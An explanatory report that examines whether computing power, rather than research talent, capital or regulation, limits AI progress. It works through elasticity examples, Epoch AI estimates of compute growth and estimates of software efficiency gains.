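# Compute as the limit on AI progress: research talent, capital and regulation compared

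## The claim and the terms it uses

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems are large neural networks, which are programs with billions of adjustable numbers. Companies tune these numbers by passing huge amounts of data through the network on specialised chips. Building such a system takes four main inputs: compute, methods, data and researchers. Compute is computing power, measured either as the number of arithmetic operations performed or as the capacity of the available chips. Methods, or algorithms, are the designs of the networks and the procedures for training them. Data is the text, code, images and practice tasks from which the networks learn. Researchers invent the methods, choose the data and decide how to use the chips, though AI systems have taken over part of that work in the past year or so.

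All of these have grown or improved together for more than a decade, which makes it hard to tell which one sets the pace. One view holds that compute does, and that the reasons for its scarcity lie largely outside the laboratory. On this view the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, depends on how much of the economy has permission to pay for and supply computing power. The productivity of researchers matters much less. The view breaks down into four premises:

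1. Growth in compute drives progress in AI.
2. More researchers, or better ones, cannot make up for missing compute.
3. Money and physical supply limit compute.
4. What governments and the public allow limits money and supply.

The conclusion depends on all four links. If researchers could replace missing chips with better methods, the politics of data centres would have little effect on the pace of AI. If chip factories were already at full capacity and nobody could build new ones any faster, changing the law would not increase the supply of chips. Each author named below argues for only one or two of the links.

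### Who holds which premise

The best-known defender of the premise that compute drives progress is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the frontier labs (the companies that develop the most capable models). In February 2026 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he still believes what he called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" in a 2017 document, which holds that clever techniques matter little and a few basic inputs matter a great deal. Compute is only one of the seven inputs he lists. It comes first, followed by data and the quality and distribution of data, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview.

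*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, goes further and tracks AI capability with a single number, effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better software. The model converts dollars invested into effective compute, and effective compute into the share of work that AI can do. Effective compute already includes the gains that researchers make by improving software, so the claim that it drives progress is compatible with researchers being responsible for most of that progress. This limits the model's use as support for the first premise, which is contestable only if it refers to physical compute.

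*How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, an early 2025 essay in Inference Magazine, states the second premise bluntly: AI labs are "constrained by computational power to run experiments, not by researchers". O’Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, makes the same argument about AI tools that speed up programming. A team with such tools can prepare a test in hours instead of days, but the test still needs time on a cluster of chips, so hardware becomes more of a constraint. O’Shei's claim is weaker than Inference Magazine's, however, because it also includes shortages of electricity, clean data and capacity to check results.

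*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, separates what is physically feasible from what companies will pay for. It estimates that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will probably be feasible by the end of the decade. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.) Such a run would exceed the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, by as much as GPT-4's run exceeded that of GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph. Whether a company attempts it depends on its willingness to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, if the investments fail to bring in revenue, companies may cut them sharply, which would slow growth in training compute and leave further gains to come more from algorithms. Physical supply also takes time to expand. Epoch AI's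 *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives lead times ranging from almost nothing for rented chips to several years for new data centres and chip factories.

A recent example of the political premise is *Power, Politics, and the Changing Geography of America’s Data Centers* (Jamison, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington. Jamison expects the 2026 elections to push developers towards worse locations and longer waits for electricity, which would make AI more expensive to provide.

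### Three uses of compute

A lab uses compute in three ways. Training compute produces a final model. Experiment compute lets researchers test ideas, often on smaller models, before the lab commits to a full training run. Inference compute runs finished models for paying customers or the lab's own staff. All three uses share the same installed compute, the total capacity in operation, so until new chips arrive, a lab can give more to one use only by taking it from another.

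Inference Magazine guessed that about 60% of a lab's compute serves customers, 30% trains the next model and 10% goes to experiments, and called these numbers extremely rough. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) uses a very different example, with 64% for research and development on capabilities, a category that does not separate experiments from training, and only 19% for customers. The example illustrates what a lab might one day disclose and does not describe a particular company. The difference between the two splits matters for the claim. A lab with Inference Magazine's split could quadruple its compute for experiments without buying more chips, by giving its researchers half the chips that serve customers. It would lose revenue, and with it some of the money for next year's chips, but "missing compute" in such a lab is partly a choice about allocation.

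Inference compute also makes compute harder to separate from researchers, because a model that can do research is labour that runs on chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, therefore argues that more compute speeds up research in two ways, by letting labs run more AI researchers and more experiments in parallel. But these two uses compete for the same hardware. Inference Magazine concluded that a lab short of compute for experiments should run no copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are no better than the best human's.

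### Binding constraints

The binding constraint on AI progress is the input that would speed progress most if it increased while all the others stayed fixed.

If a lab's staff can design 100 experiments a week but its chips can run only 50, the lab completes 50 and the other designs wait. The table shows what happens when the lab adds either staff or chips.

| Designs per week | Runs the chips allow | Experiments completed | What limits the lab |
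|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 | Chips |
| 200 | 50 | 50 | Chips |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | Both equally |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | Staff |
| 200 | 200 | 200 | Both equally |

Doubling the lab's chips doubles its output, while doubling its staff only lengthens the queue. Doubling the chips again adds no output, because staff are now the limit, and the lab has to hire to get more from its hardware. "Compute is the bottleneck" is therefore a claim about a particular lab at a particular time, and the lab can make it false by buying more chips.

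In a similar example from Inference Magazine, a mill automates its weaving while its packaging machine is already running at its limit. The mill saves resources but ships no more cotton. Weaving and packaging are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. Taxis and underground trains are closer to substitutes, since a traveller can take one instead of the other.

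Real research is less rigid than the table. A staff with 200 designs and enough chips to test 50 can choose the most promising 50, which will probably give better results than an arbitrary 50. Good engineers may also find a way to run each test in half the chip time, so that the same hardware can handle 100 tests. In both cases extra labour partly substitutes for extra chips. The main dispute over the second premise is how far this substitution can go, and the answer depends heavily on how one models research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) found compute and labour to be strong substitutes under one set of assumptions and strong complements under another.

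### Elasticity

When two inputs each partly limit progress, it is more useful to ask how much each one matters. Economists measure this with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent. In the first row of the table, the elasticity of completed experiments is one with respect to chips and zero with respect to staff. In most real cases, both elasticities lie between zero and one.

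When an elasticity is constant, multiplying an input by *m* multiplies the output by *m* raised to the power of the elasticity. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how fast a lab should develop AI when it does not know how well its safety research will go, works through an example with an elasticity of one half for research compute. At that value, twice the compute gives about 1.4 times the research speed, four times the compute gives twice the speed, and ten times the compute gives about 3.2 times the speed. A Google DeepMind researcher quoted by Inference Magazine guessed that ten times the compute would make the company's Gemini programme perhaps five times faster, which implies an elasticity of about 0.7. The first elasticity is a modelling assumption and the second is based on a remark in an interview, so neither should carry much weight as a measurement.

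An input's contribution to progress depends on both its elasticity and how fast the input grows, so the input with the highest elasticity may not have contributed the most. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) gives research labour an elasticity of 0.8, which means that doubling the labour would raise research output by about 74%. It also describes Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as the primary driver of progress in AI. An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose the number of researchers rises by 5% a year and has an elasticity of 0.8, while compute rises by 50% a year and has an elasticity of 0.2. Researchers then add about 4% a year to output and compute adds about 8%. Compute drives most of the growth, even though a 10% increase in researchers would raise output more than a 10% increase in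 compute.

The first premise is about what drives growth, and the second is about what would happen if a lab had more of one input but not the other. Evidence for one premise does not necessarily support the other, but people arguing about AI timelines often conflate them.

Ten per cent more chips may also cost far more or far less than ten per cent more staff. A well-run lab would buy chips and hire people until the last dollar spent on each brought the same amount of progress. Neither would then be scarcer than the other in any sense the lab could act on, and money would be the limit. This is one way to get from the second premise to the third.

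### Levels and growth rates

"More compute" can mean a higher level or faster growth. A company with 100 units of capacity that adds 100 units every year doubles its capacity in the first year, grows by half in the second and by a third in the third (ignoring chips that wear out). Its spending is steady and its stock of chips keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. To keep doubling, it must install twice as much new compute each year as the year before, which it can do only by spending more or by getting more capacity for each dollar. *GATE* points out that a software improvement makes the whole installed stock more productive, while a hardware improvement affects only the chips bought after it.

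*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) relates AI progress to the growth rate of compute. It measures progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. The time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. From this and a model of how algorithms improve, the paper derives that the growth rate of the time horizon must be proportional to that of compute. If compute grew at half its former rate, the time horizon would too. The result depends on the model, in which investment in compute feeds algorithmic progress in a way that excludes runaway improvement from software alone, so anyone who expects such a runaway will reject the derivation.

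Growth in compute also changes the effect of a delay or a limit. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a lab that devotes half of its compute to capability research. If the lab starts a year late, it can follow the same research path with one eighth of its compute, because its total has quadrupled by then. A limit on the share of compute that goes to research therefore allows more research compute as the total grows, unlike a limit on the amount.

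Steady growth in compute need not produce steady progress. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), installed compute doubles every six months and the research elasticity is one half, so research capacity doubles once a year. But better models also make research more productive. With the same compute, research runs ten times as fast once AI surpasses human scientists in every field as it did when AI had just automated coding. Both causes accelerate progress, so the acceleration alone does not show how much of it came from compute.

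### Progress and its effects

The claim is about progress in capability, meaning what the best AI systems can do. How quickly those abilities change medicine, employment or economic output is a separate matter. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasised this distinction in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restate it for a period of much stronger systems in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of change in society depends more on how fast people and organisations can change. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years.

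Economists have made a similar case about growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI capabilities are already exploding, but still consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline.

Neither argument counts against the claim about compute, which could be entirely right about capability even if daily life changed slowly. But slow adoption reduces revenue, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists low consumer trust and companies' difficulty adopting AI among the reasons huge investments remain risky. If the effects arrive late enough, the money for further compute may run out, which would slow progress.

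### Two senses of "permission"

Much depends on what it means for the economy to have permission to pay for compute. In a wide sense, permission comes from everyone with a say, including investors, lenders, company boards and lawmakers. This sense would include Amodei's own caution. He explained in the February interview that Anthropic spends less aggressively than the largest cloud companies because even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company, as Fortune (2026) reported. It would also include the public mood. Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, warned at Davos in January 2026 that the industry could "lose even the social permission" to use scarce energy for AI if the results did not improve people's lives, as Windows Central reported.

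The claim can hardly be false when read this broadly. Whenever the world builds less compute than it physically could, someone has declined to pay for the rest, and the shortfall counts as a lack of permission. Both a boom and a crash in spending would fit the claim, so evidence can't test it.

From here on, "permission" has the narrow sense, which leaves more room for error. Permission is missing when a legislature, regulator, court or local council, or public pressure acting through one of them, stops, delays or raises the cost of compute that somebody is willing to pay for and able to build. An investor's reluctance is classed under money. The test, as for any other constraint, is whether more compute would appear if the rule were lifted and budgets and factories stayed the same. If every chip for the next two years already has a buyer and a building to go into, abolishing every planning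 law in the country would not produce more chips, and the fourth premise fails for those two years.

A data centre's wait for electricity is a supply problem if transformers are unavailable and a regulatory one if a regulator has not approved the connection. Public anger of the kind Nadella described counts as regulation only when it leads to a refused permit, a special tariff or a new law. Even a refused permit may not reduce the total compute built. Jamison expects some states to lose AI investment to others, and a project that moves to another state adds as much compute as before, but later and at a higher cost.

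Governments could also restrict what companies do with compute they already have. Larsen and Dean propose shifting it from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work, under independent audit. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on compute for capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a self-accelerating rise in AI capability, by a year. If a government imposed such a cap, permission would slow progress without reducing companies' chips or money, and so would bypass the third premise.

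### Rival positions

The oldest alternative is that talent is scarcer than hardware. A survey of more than four hundred AI researchers by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University gives this view some support, since more respondents named talent than compute as important to a project's success. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues asked US researchers explicitly about the binding constraint in *Resource Democratization*.

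Others think AI systems will soon supply so much research labour that hardware no longer limits how fast AI progresses. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own algorithms without new chips or data centres. If that can happen, the second premise is wrong in the case that matters most, and restrictions on new construction would come too late to have much effect.

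Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, doubts that a loop in which better AI speeds up AI research can sustain itself. Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger than it is, and that merely keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. This is consistent with the view that compute limits progress, though Naam's reason is that each improvement is harder to find than the last.

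A narrower disagreement is over whether financing limits compute. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, examines Anthropic's expansion and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. If so, the near-term limits would be physical supply and permission.

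## How fast computing power for AI is growing

If growth in compute drives progress in AI, forecasts depend on how fast compute grows. The total computing power of the world's AI chips multiplies by about two to three each year, but compute for the largest training runs and at some of the leading labs grows faster. The difference matters because growth compounds. Over three years, doubling every year multiplies compute by 8, tripling by 27 and quadrupling by 64.

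Growth of 2.5 times a year means that each year's figure is 2.5 times the one before. At that steady rate, the figure doubles about every nine months. The doubling time in years is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor, which for a factor of 2.5 is 0.693 / 0.916, or 0.76.

| Quantity | Period | Growth a year (range) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New compute worldwide | since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
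| New compute worldwide, earlier estimate | 2022 to 2025 | 3.3× (2.7–4.1×) | 7 months |
| Installed compute worldwide | 2025 | about 3× | 8 months |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2019 to 2025 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Largest single data centre | August 2024 to May 2026 | 3.3× (2.3–5.1×) | 7 months |
| Largest training runs | 2010 to 2024 | 4–5× | 5 to 6 months |
| OpenAI's power capacity | end of 2023 to end of 2025 | 3.1× | 7 months |
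| OpenAI's compute spending | to 2026 | 3× | 8 months |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 2023 to 2026 | 4× | 6 months |
| Capacity for running AI agents | one year, to 2026 | 4.6× | 5 months |

Nearly all of these numbers come from Epoch AI, which estimates chip sales from company accounts, other financial disclosures and analysts' reports. Several rows use the same chip data, so an error in that data would affect them all.

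### New compute and the choice of period

The broadest measure is the capacity of all the AI chips sold in a quarter. To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 at 8-bit arithmetic. The A100, the H100's predecessor, counts as about 0.32 of a unit, and the B300, which Nvidia sold in large numbers in 2025, as about 2.5.

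Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You (2026) estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that these quarterly sales have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. In 2023 the factor was roughly 6, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. There are signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI notes that they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had not yet recorded any sales of it in the quarter that ended in July.

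Epoch AI earlier estimated growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales, which assumes a constant growth rate. The newer estimate of 2.5 falls just below that interval, but the two hardly conflict, because the interval is for a single rate fitted to all the years since 2022, including the surge of 2023.

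Estimates of Nvidia's sales, which cover every year, show how the growth rate depends on the starting date. In the third quarter of 2022, the company sold about 74,000 H100-equivalents. Third-quarter sales then rose to 343,000 in 2023, 832,000 in 2024 and 2.37 million in 2025. Growth averaged 3.2 times a year from 2022 to 2025, but 2.6 times a year from 2023 to 2025. The rate is also lower when measured from an earlier date. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown by about 2.3 times a year since 2019.

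The earlier estimate may also be slightly too high because data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin only in 2024, so part of that year's rise comes from adding these companies to the data. Epoch AI thinks the effect on the growth rate is probably minimal, but in its table the three companies make up about a quarter of the computing capacity sold in the first three months of 2024.

### Installed compute

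The world's installed compute has recently grown faster than the amount added each year. Epoch AI estimates that installed compute tripled in 2025, while the amount added was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024.

The two figures are consistent because the stock's growth rate adjusts only gradually to that of new compute. Suppose the stock was 100 units at the end of 2024. Tripling it in 2025 means adding 200 units. If that was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024, then 2024 began with 26 units and added 74. The stock therefore grew almost fourfold in 2024 and threefold in 2025. If new compute then grows 2.5-fold a year, 2026 would add 500 units and bring the stock to 800, which is 2.7 times the year before. In 2027 the stock would grow 2.6-fold. The tripling in 2025 therefore partly reflects the earlier boom.

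This ignores chips that wear out. Epoch AI ignores them too, on the grounds that the stock grows far faster than it depreciates. Epoch AI's data also track chips sold, which may take months to reach a working data centre.

### Spending and price-performance

The effects of higher spending and better price-performance (capacity per dollar) multiply. If spending rises by 70% and price-performance improves by 30%, new compute grows by a factor of 1.7 × 1.3, or about 2.2.

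Both of those inputs are realistic. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure, meaning their spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings, has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023. Over two and a half to three years, that is growth of 60% to 75% a year. Growth has been faster more recently. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the combined total for Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet at about $97 billion in 2020, more than $400 billion in 2025 and a projected $800 billion or more in 2026. Doubled spending with the same 30% improvement would give growth of 2.6 times.

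For price-performance, Epoch AI's estimates of chip prices imply that Nvidia's customers paid about $37,000 per H100-equivalent in the third quarter of 2022 and about $16,600 three years later. That is an improvement of 30% a year on average, but it came in jumps:

| Year to the third quarter of | Growth in Nvidia compute sold | Growth in spending on it | Change in compute per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
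| 2023 | 4.6× | 3.4× | 1.4× |
| 2024 | 2.4× | 2.5× | 0.97× |
| 2025 | 2.9× | 1.7× | 1.7× |

In the year to the third quarter of 2024, all the growth in computing power for AI came from higher spending. Nvidia's customers were still buying mostly H100s, along with the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market that offers much less compute per dollar. A year later the Blackwell generation (the B200 and B300) had arrived, and better chips contributed as much to growth as extra spending. A slow quarter or two just before a new generation is therefore weak evidence of a lasting slowdown. The split between spending and better chips is approximate because Epoch AI assigns one price to each model of chip, which misses discounts and price changes.

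Spending on Nvidia's chips grew by about 2.4 times a year over these three years, much faster than the cloud companies' total capital expenditure did, because AI chips were taking a growing share of that budget and other buyers were entering the market. Total capital expenditure is only a loose guide to how much compute companies are buying, partly because it also covers land, buildings and power equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh attributes roughly two-thirds of the cost of a 200-megawatt training campus, about $8.2 billion in total, to computing equipment.

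Custom chips can also raise the total sharply. Broadcom makes TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% between its second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips. The combined compute of the chips shipped doubled, because the newer chips were also about 20% more powerful on average.

### The largest machines and sites

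World totals include chips in thousands of places. Training a frontier model requires many chips working together, so for the most capable models, growth in the largest systems may matter more than growth in the world total.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled public data on more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. The computing performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, as both the number of chips and the performance of each chip grew 1.6-fold a year. Epoch AI reported that the cost of the leading systems doubled every 13 months, or grew 1.9-fold a year. Dividing 2.5 by 1.9 gives an improvement in performance per dollar of about 30% a year. The study could have missed systems whose owners did not disclose them.

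The computing power of the largest single data centre has grown faster. Epoch AI usually estimates a site's power capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements, then estimates how many chips that power could run. In August 2024 the largest site was a Google data centre in Papillion, Nebraska, with 80,000 H100-equivalents. By the end of May 2026 it was Meta's Prometheus site, with 760,000. The fitted trend is growth of 3.3 times a year, or a doubling every seven months.

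That trend rests on ten uncertain data points. Epoch AI expects its estimate of a record site's capacity to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value about 80% of the time, and its estimate of the date to be within three months. It ran 1,000 simulations that randomly shifted the data by similar amounts. The middle 90% of the simulated growth rates ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, which Epoch AI calls an illustrative range rather than a true confidence interval. The largest sites may therefore have grown no faster than the world total.

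The record for computing power at a single site also rises in steps. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, until the second half of 2027. Two much bigger sites would then bring the record back to its trend. Growth measured between mid-2026 and mid-2027 would therefore be almost zero.

### Training runs

The compute for a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the share of that speed the lab achieves in practice, and the length of the run. For example, an H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision used for training. If a lab runs 100,000 of them at 40% of that speed for 100 days, the run uses about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a lab discloses the model's size and the amount of training data, outsiders can calculate the total from those instead.

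All the published estimates are well above three times a year:

- *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives 4.1 times a year since 2010 for the most notable models.
- For models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute at their release, Epoch AI found 5.3 times a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.9 to 5.7.
- For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI gives about 5 times a year, with an interval of 4 to 6.

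Epoch AI also tested whether the growth rate had changed over time. No alternative model fitted the data reliably better than simple exponential growth, though Epoch AI could not rule out an acceleration.

These are historical rates, and few labs have disclosed enough about their training since early 2025 for outsiders to extend them. The largest run in Epoch AI's records is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest run kept growing 4.5 times a year, it would be about eight times that size by late 2026. It is not publicly known whether any lab has carried out a run that large. Labs have also been giving more of their compute to experiments and to running models, so the largest run could grow more slowly even if a lab's total compute keeps rising at the old pace.

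Training runs grew faster than the leading supercomputers because their size also depends on how long they last and how fully they use the chips. A lab whose cluster grows 2.5-fold can increase its training run fourfold by training for 60% longer, or by combining longer training with fuller use of the chips. This source of growth is limited because developers don't want to wait several years for a model to finish training.

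### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's growth is the easiest to follow, because the company measures its data-centre capacity in gigawatts of power. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. That is 9.5 times as much in two years, or 3.1 times a year. These figures are rounded, so "0.2" could stand for anything between 0.15 and 0.25. Rounding alone means that capacity could have grown by between 2.2 and 4.3 times in 2024, and by between 2.8 and 3.5 times in 2025.

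Growth in power understates growth in compute, since newer chips do more with each watt. Based on the rated power in Epoch AI's sales data, a kilowatt of A100s provides about 0.8 H100-equivalents of compute, a kilowatt of H100s about 1.4 and a kilowatt of B200s about 2.1. In its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Epoch AI reasons that OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips and rents them on long contracts, so each year's added power presumably went to the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at about that time. On this basis, Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI's compute grew by about 4 times a year in 2024 and 2025. If OpenAI got the newest chips earlier than other customers, the true figure is higher.

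By Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, close to $40 billion at an annual rate, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This spending about quadrupled each year. OpenAI's compute spending tripled each year.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 fits the same trend. It uses press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and earned a gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion. Epoch AI counted the remaining 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, as the cost of running models for customers. The total of $6.8 billion is almost 16 times the 2023 figure, or about fourfold growth each year. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the press reports, and some of the $2.7 billion may have paid for things other than compute.

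Compute can grow faster or slower than spending because the price of compute changes. If a dollar buys 30% more compute each year, OpenAI's tripled spending would buy 3.9 times as much, close to the fourfold growth that Epoch AI derived from OpenAI's power capacity. On the same assumption, Anthropic's compute would have grown more than fivefold a year. But labs rent much of their capacity, and rents can rise when chips are short, even while the hardware improves.

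### How a lab can outgrow the world

A lab's compute grows when the world's compute grows or when the lab's share of it rises. In 2025 OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold and the world's about threefold, so OpenAI's share rose by about a third. The compute used in a training run can also grow if the lab devotes a larger share of its chips to that run.

A lab's compute cannot grow faster than the world total indefinitely. Suppose a lab has 5% of the world's compute, and its compute quadruples each year while the total grows by a factor of 2.5. Its share rises by a factor of 1.6 each year, to 8%, 13%, 20%, 33%, 52% and 84%, and in the seventh year it would need more chips than exist. The lab would have to slow to the world's pace well before then, unless its demand made the world build faster. Growth in the world total therefore limits every lab over a decade or more, but a single lab can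 grow much faster over two or three years.

### Capacity for running agents

Raw compute is a poor guide to how many AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) the world's chips can run. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) estimates that capacity for agent work grew by a factor of 4.6 over the year, while 8-bit compute grew by a factor of 2.6. Each unit of raw compute could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

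The main reason is memory. A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, the chips must read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, whose trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips can move 576 terabytes a second, so reading all the weights once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. Each such read can serve hundreds of users at once, but the rack must also read a separate record of each user's earlier text, and that record grows with the length of the task.

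During this stage the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data. When the chips process the user's input, they can handle all the tokens in parallel, so arithmetic limits the speed instead. Agents use memory heavily because they carry long histories of instructions, files and earlier steps. Epoch AI represented agents' work with inputs of 25,000 and 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 tokens of output, compared with 8,000 input tokens for ordinary use.

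A count of 8-bit operations misses improvements in memory. Epoch AI's sales data count a B300 the same as a B200, yet a rack of the newer B300s holds 20.7 terabytes of fast memory instead of 13.4, and performs 4-bit arithmetic, which many companies use to run models, 50% faster. A company that replaced its B200s with B300s could serve more agents with the same raw compute. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore presents an index that adds memory and communication between chips to the count of operations. Communication matters because a large model is spread over many chips, which have to exchange results at every step.

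The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can read their memory, was growing 4.1 times a year and compute 3.4 times. When it modelled a single AI model running on the world's Blackwell chips, capacity grew about 3.4 times a year for both short and long tasks, because compute, the slower-growing of the two, eventually sets the limit. This calculation included communication between chips only as a general loss of efficiency. Both estimates hold the AI model fixed, so neither counts further gains from software that makes models cheaper to run.

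## How much of AI progress comes from more compute

As algorithms and data improve, training a model of a given ability takes fewer operations each year. Forecasters call this yearly fall software progress. If software improves faster than compute grows, the first premise looks weak.

### Effective compute

Suppose a lab trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP last year, and better software now lets it match that model with a third of the compute. If the lab also trains its next model with 4.5 times as much compute as it used last year, its effective compute rises by a factor of 3 × 4.5, or 13.5. With last year's software, the lab would have needed 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP to get the same result.

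The two factors multiply, so their contributions add up only on a logarithmic scale. In this example, compute accounts for log 4.5 / log 13.5, or 58%, of the growth. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of software progress, keeping growth in training compute at 4.5-fold a year, the middle of the range for the largest training runs up to 2024.

| Software progress a year | Growth in effective compute | Share due to physical compute |
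|---|---|---|
| 2× | 9× | 68% |
| 3× | 13.5× | 58% |
| 6× | 27× | 46% |
| 10× | 45× | 40% |
| 16× | 72× | 35% |
| 50× | 225× | 28% |

### Estimates of software progress

One way to estimate software progress is to pick a capability level, such as a benchmark score, and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. Usually only a handful of models are at that level, and comparing a single pair can give an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a factor of more than 200 million in a year. Anson Ho, who reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in 2026, treats such cases as outliers and uses the median across many capability levels.

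The alternative is to fit a statistical model, an equation relating capability to compute and release date, to many AI models at once. Researchers then calculate how much extra compute would match a year of software improvement. This uses more of the data but gives wrong results if the equation is wrong. A model that Ho published with colleagues in 2024 assumed that all labs have equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill of MIT has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

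The main estimates, including one by Aaron Scher, differ widely:

| Estimate | Software progress a year | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3.5× | 2–37× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 2–50× (95%, across families of models) |
| Scher, 2025 | 16× | 2–200× (80%, around an overall guess of 20×) |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

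Most of these estimates largely leave out post-training, in which a lab further trains a model that has learned to predict text, for example to reason through problems. Labs publish little about how much compute they use for it. Ho's best guess does include post-training, though Ho says it could easily change. Benchmarks bias the estimates in the other direction, because labs can train models to do well on the tests that researchers use to measure progress, and the gains may not fully carry over to other work.

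Ho estimates a lower rate of progress, 2 to 5 times a year, from a single comparison of two models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

The evidence doesn't support an estimate of software progress much more precise than "several times a year." At the low end of that range, compute contributes more to AI progress than software does, and at Ho's higher best guess, it contributes about 40%. Compute would matter in either case, but at Ho's rate it would be hard to call it the main driver, unless growth in compute is itself responsible for much of the software progress.

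### Why software gains may depend on scale

Some of the measured gain in software efficiency may itself come from more compute. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out almost six years apart. If software had become 10 times more efficient each year, it would have improved about a million times over that period, yet Ho notes that the two models' algorithms look fairly similar. One explanation is that some inventions save a larger share of the compute in bigger training runs. Measured efficiency would then rise as runs grow, even if nobody invented anything new.

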